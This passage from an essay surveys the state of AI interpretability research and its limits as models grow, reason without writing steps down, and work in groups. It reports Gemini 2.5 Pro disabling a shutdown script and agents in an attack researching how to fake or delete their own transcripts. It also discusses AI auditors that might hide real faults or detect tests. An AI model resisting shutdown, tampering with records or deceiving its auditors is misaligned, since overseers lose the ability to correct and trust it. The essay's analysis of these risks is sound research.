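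An audit also has to affect what the company does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute. Interpretability would suit this system because an evaluator could use it to test a narrow claim, such as that a model's good behavior doesn't depend on recognizing that it is being tested.

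### Talks between the United States and China

The treaties Critch hopes for would be hardest to reach between the United States and China, which don't appear to have agreed on any way to verify each other's models. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

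The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. Interpretability would do little to verify such a promise, because whether a person has to approve a strike depends on the chain of command and the software around the model. It would be more useful for checking a promise about the model itself, such as one that it won't launch an attack without an order. But each country would first have to let the other's inspectors, or a third party both trust, examine a system it has strong reasons to keep secret.

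## Where interpretability lags as AI systems grow

Even an inspector whom both sides trust needs tools that work on the system being inspected. AI systems have changed a great deal since 2020, when Critch predicted that interpretability would largely catch up with the need for it by 2030.

### Critch's forecast

Critch scored each research area for neglect, meaning how far its technical progress falls short of what the world needs, so an area with many researchers can still score high. He gave interpretability 8 out of 10 for 2015 and 6 for 2020, and forecast a 2 for 2030. He expected agent foundations to drop only from 8 in 2020 to 7 in 2030. He was more hopeful about interpretability because he thought companies would need it to build their products. If interpretability's score fell steadily from 2020 to 2030, it would be about 3.6 in 2026.

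Interpretability now has a sizeable workforce. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a 2025 survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse-engineering networks. The survey's *Other interpretability* adds 30 to 60 for work outside the usual categories. The overview, *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, lists 33 papers on reverse-engineering, 11 on lie detectors and 9 on extracting what a model knows, but this is only a selection of the published work.

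The price of Goodfire shows growth, though these figures don't. Longterm Wiki, whose numbers are rough, puts spending on the whole field at $50 million to $100 million a year. It lists a $50 million funding round for Goodfire in April 2025 and a $1.25 billion valuation in February 2026. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI then held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work. The reported price of more than $5 billion would be at least four times the February valuation.

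Critch's reason for expecting progress has held up less well, because companies have sold chatbots and coding agents to huge numbers of people without understanding how these systems work. Amodei points out that this ignorance still keeps AI out of some markets. Some financial and safety-critical businesses avoid it because nobody can put firm limits on its errors, and mortgage lenders may have a legal duty to explain their decisions. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues more broadly that people who build neural networks should be able to understand, edit and debug them, as people who build ordinary software can. These are good reasons to buy interpretability tools, but a company can also sell its model to customers who don't ask for explanations.

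Potts (2025) wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organized. He thought the field's pace of innovation was incredible and its number of successes was rising fast, yet researchers were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

More people and money lower the neglect score only if the tools improve faster than the need for them grows. In December 2026 Anthropic still considered white-box monitoring too unreliable to be its main safeguard, according to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's research plans. A score of 3.6 therefore looks optimistic. Models have become larger, work for longer, write down less of their reasoning and increasingly work in groups. Interpretability methods have kept up with some of these changes much better than others.

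### Larger models

Interpretability researchers have kept up best with growth in model size. Google DeepMind reports that sparse autoencoders still worked when researchers scaled them up to frontier models, and Anthropic has used most of the main interpretability methods on its commercial models.

| Method | A large model it has worked on | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Claude Opus 4.6 | Little computing, but someone has to choose the concept |
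| Sparse autoencoders | GPT-4 | The copy of the activations loses information the model uses |
| Attribution graphs | Claude Opus 4.6 | A trained person may need an hour or two to read one |
| Natural language autoencoders | Claude Mythos 5 | About 500 tokens of explanation for each position |
| Introspection adapters | Llama 3.3 70B | Training needs hundreds of altered copies of a model |
| Weight-sparse training | Small coding models | 100 to 1,000 times the computing of an ordinary model |

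Some interpretability methods need more compute as the model being explained grows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both halves of a natural language autoencoder as copies of the target model, so a bigger target needs a bigger explainer. Explaining every position in a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens, written by a model roughly as large as the target. Faster computers don't reduce this work relative to running the target, because they speed up the target too. Explaining only 50 positions, as Anthropic did when it measured suspicion of being tested, cuts the total to about 25,000 tokens.

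Google DeepMind's team wrote in December 2025 that it saw no sign of inherently interpretable models becoming efficient enough for frontier use. Two months later, Guide Labs released Steerling. Its low overhead weakens that judgement, but most of its computation is still unreadable.

### Long tasks

Long reasoning is a bigger obstacle to interpretability than model size. According to Google DeepMind's team, most existing techniques don't work well on the behaviour that now matters most, which tends to involve agents that reason at length in complicated environments.

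An attribution graph explains one token, but an agent may write 20,000 tokens before it does something harmful, and each token is sampled at random from the model's probabilities. Suppose an agent is deciding what to do with some files, and the model gives "delete" a probability of 51% and "keep" 49%. The agent samples one word and reads it back, and the rest of the task may depend on which word it was. Gradients can't trace an effect through this sampling step, because a small change in the probabilities usually leaves the chosen word the same and occasionally replaces it with a different one.

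Researchers can still find out which sentences mattered by resampling. They cut off the model's reasoning just before a sentence and let the model finish 100 times, then do the same from just after the sentence. If the agent deletes the files in 30 of the runs that start before the sentence and 80 of those that start after it, the sentence raised the chance of deletion by about 50 percentage points. This can understate a sentence's importance, because the model may write something similar in the runs that start before it. Testing every sentence in a chain of 300 takes 30,100 runs, 100 from each of 301 points. If the agent was using email or websites, researchers also have to recreate these at every point.

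Sometimes only a few moments in a model's reasoning matter. The DeepMind team describes a project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, who compared a reasoning model with a base model that lacked the extra training in reasoning. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsidered. The base model could reconsider fairly well if the researchers wrote "Wait" for it, but it was bad at choosing when to reconsider.

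Venhoff and Arcuschin let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when to steer the base model into reconsidering. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Someone studying a long chain of thought could therefore start with the places where the model reconsiders, although a decision to deceive might not be marked as obviously.

Reading what a model wrote is often quicker than analysing its internals. The DeepMind team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a set of maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. Elaborate white-box methods were expensive on such a large model, so the researchers began with its chain of thought. Gemini seemed confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear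 in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

The prompt experiment is good evidence, and nobody had to look inside the model to get it. But the researchers got their hypothesis from the chain of thought, and it will be harder to find hypotheses this way if models write down less of their reasoning.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

A model can reason within a single run of the network without writing the steps down, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it identified Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin. The number of layers limits how many steps it can take in sequence. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can start again from the first layer and build on that result. Models have therefore tended to write out their reasoning on hard problems, which lets people read it, but a model that can take more steps in a single run needs to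 write out less.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which means a monitor can learn less from it about what the model is doing.

OpenAI's result is more direct evidence of a problem than the Mythos 5.2 result, because Mythos 5.2 might still write out most of its reasoning in ordinary use, even if it can solve more problems without doing so. But both results suggest that a model's written reasoning can omit steps, and together they are the best argument for white-box monitoring, because activations can reveal those steps. Sina reports that Anthropic's white-box methods can already help find problems that black-box monitoring may miss.

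Future models may not use words for their intermediate steps. Some experimental designs pass a vector from one step to the next, and a vector can carry far more information than a token. If companies adopt such a design, developers would need a translation tool to recover what they can now read directly. Researchers can practise on the experimental models, but they don't know whether these resemble the ones that companies will use.

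### Many agents at once

Interpretability needs only one person and one AI system. In his discussion with Christiano, however, Critch put the largest share of his probability of existential failure on causes other than a single system whose aims differ from those of its users or creators. He also expected AI systems to act too quickly for people to monitor, so that other algorithms would have to hold them accountable.

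A group of AI systems can cause harm that no member represents internally. Suppose ten companies each have an agent that draws water from the same reservoir, which refills at 100 units a day. Each agent takes 12 units a day because its owner's permit allows that much. Together they take 120, and the reservoir slowly empties. An auditor who understood every agent perfectly would find that each was trying to follow its permit. To predict the shortage, the auditor would also have to add up the withdrawals and know how the agents would respond to a falling water level.

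Probes, attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders read the activations of one model at a time. An investigator can use them on each agent in a group, but the false alarms add up. At the 28% false-alarm rate estimated for the probe that detects agents' false claims, a group of 1,200 honest agents would produce about 336 false alarms to investigate.

Another possibility is to have a separate model read the messages agents send each other and probe that model, much as Zhang and colleagues did with transcripts from Gemini agents. This could work even if the agents belonged to companies that wouldn't share their weights. But it would detect only what the messages reveal, and a monitor that simply read the messages might do as well.

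The investigations of the Hugging Face attack made little or no use of interpretability. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page report. METR relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, and it found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. Henry argues that the main model seemed unreadable because nobody had read its internals, though he accepts that the tools for doing this in such an episode are young.

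OpenAI might not have needed interpretability to stop the attack. It says the chain-of-thought monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the monitor wasn't running at the time. White-box methods could have been more useful for investigating the attack afterwards. For instance, investigators with access to the model might have checked whether an agent's activations represented the attack before the agent read about the plan on the message board, or only after. This would help distinguish agents that came up with the idea themselves from agents that copied it.

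### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal because these problems were so difficult. Nanda (2025) presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and the team's post explains the reasons. The team was disappointed by progress across the field, including its own. Networks seemed to spread features across several layers, compensated when researchers removed a component, and increasingly worked through long tasks. Sparse autoencoders still made significant errors, which showed no sign of going away.

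The team now starts by deciding what it wants to be able to do with future systems, such as find their hidden goals. It then chooses a "proxy task", a test on present models that should measure progress towards that ability. One of its examples is searching for the objective planted in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team tries simple methods first and develops complicated ones only when the simple ones fail.

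The team took this approach partly because it regretted how it had worked in 2024. It spent much of that year on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations using few features. The researchers couldn't tell from a better score what they could do with the autoencoder. They learned more from their test on harmful requests.

A proxy task can mislead people too. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only a model's explicit admissions, such as the thought "I should lie now". It could score very well on a poor test and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

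Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that his team previously aimed mainly to break networks into interpretable components and describe how they interact. The team now gives more weight to research that is likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team instead wants its work to be useful within about ten years, although it particularly values work that would help if human-level AI arrives in two to five years.

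Lindsey emphasizes the growing need for this work. His team wants to catch misaligned reasoning that models don't write down and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It has put a lot of effort into investigating Anthropic's recent incidents, including the one the UK AI Security Institute reported. The team also wants to predict the effects of alignment training, which Lindsey says often generalizes poorly. For example, attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team still does some basic research on how models think.

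Anthropic's doubts about white-box monitoring suggest that the company is still far from its goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027.

### The case for long-term research

Google DeepMind's team doesn't want everyone to stop reverse-engineering networks. It calls this work "one bet among several" and admits that it might succeed with more time and money. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many people should do this work and how to judge their results.

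A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The commenter imagined Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans they expected to work within ten years. This is a fair warning against demanding a practical use too early. But people remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded, so the examples don't show how often such research proves useful.

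*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to how pragmatic interpretability research evaluates projects. Researchers compare white-box methods, which have extra overhead, with black-box methods, which don't. They continue the projects that win this comparison, even if others would have taught them more about how models work. The essay also argues that natural language autoencoders fail both as practical tools and as a way to understand models, because nobody can trace an explanation to the part of the activation that produced it, and the explanation may be made up.

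The criticism of natural language autoencoders is too harsh, since they led Anthropic to discover the bad translations in its training data. The objection to the scoring is stronger, especially if black-box methods are getting worse. A white-box method that loses to reading the chain of thought today might win on a model that writes down much less of its reasoning. Researchers taking the pragmatic approach could allow for this by also comparing the methods on tasks where the monitor can't see the written reasoning.

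ARC's plans show what long-term research might provide that the newer programmes don't aim for. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a process with four steps:

1. Monitor training and detect structure as the model acquires it.
2. Use this structure to improve an estimator, a procedure that predicts the model's behaviour from how the model works instead of from samples of what it does.
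3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs the model will receive, and estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model to make this estimate lower.

Developers wouldn't have to wait for even one catastrophic failure in testing. However, in the final step the model could change in ways that make the estimate wrong instead of learning to behave more safely, which is the worry Nanda had about training against any tool.

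Shallow Review counted about three times as many people in reverse-engineering as in the category that includes pragmatic work. Other categories, such as lie detection, also contain practical research, and the count came before Anthropic's announcement. Still, the count suggests that long-term research wasn't close to dying out when Google DeepMind's team changed direction. Moving some people to urgent problems seems reasonable as long as groups like ARC can continue.

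### Having AI do the interpreting

If models keep growing faster than the number of people who study them, AI systems will have to do more of the interpretability work. They already label neurons, interpret attribution graphs and run audits. Sina reports that AI research agents at Anthropic have made some early progress locating the parts of a model involved in alignment problems.

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a system that would let experts in fields other than machine learning question a model, get an explanation in terms they know, and order a correction. A doctor, for instance, might ask why a medical model had recommended a drug and tell the system to stop the model relying on an irrelevant detail. The doctor wouldn't need to know how neural networks work, but without that knowledge would find it hard to notice if the system had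 given the wrong explanation or had fixed one fault by creating another. Barez presents the idea as an agenda of eight connected research questions.

Automation makes each explanation cheaper, but a long task needs many explanations. Patel and colleagues paid 5 to 60 cents to label each graph for a small model. At that rate, labelling one graph for every token in a 1,000-token reply would cost $50 to $600. A company could afford this for a serious incident but not for everyday monitoring, so it would need a cheaper method to decide which replies to examine.

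It is harder to know whether to trust the AI system that does the interpreting. It may make mistakes, as when activation oracles invent details. A more capable system might also mislead people deliberately, for instance to protect a model that shares its aims. Investigators may have few alternatives, as METR found when it used GPT-5.6 to read the Hugging Face transcripts even though one version of that model had played a small part in the attack.

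People can often check a reported problem without trusting whoever reported it. If an AI investigator reports that a group of neurons makes a model cheat, a researcher can switch them off and see whether the cheating stops. If the investigator traces the cheating to a set of training examples, someone can read them. An AI system could search for months and produce a finding that people can check in an afternoon.

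A report that nothing is wrong is much harder to check than a report of a fault. Developers can test an AI auditor by planting faults in some models. Suppose a developer plants faults in 20 of 1,000 models, and the auditor finds the faults in 19 of them. This suggests that it finds about 95% of faults, but only if it searches as hard and reports as honestly when it examines the other 980. An auditor that could tell which models were tests might report the planted faults and omit real ones.

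Developers can make deception by AI auditors less likely by using auditors from different companies or having an older model check the results. The weakness that may keep an older model from planning a deception may also keep it from noticing one. Until developers have a better way to test AI auditors, they can rely on them more to find faults than to confirm that a model has none.
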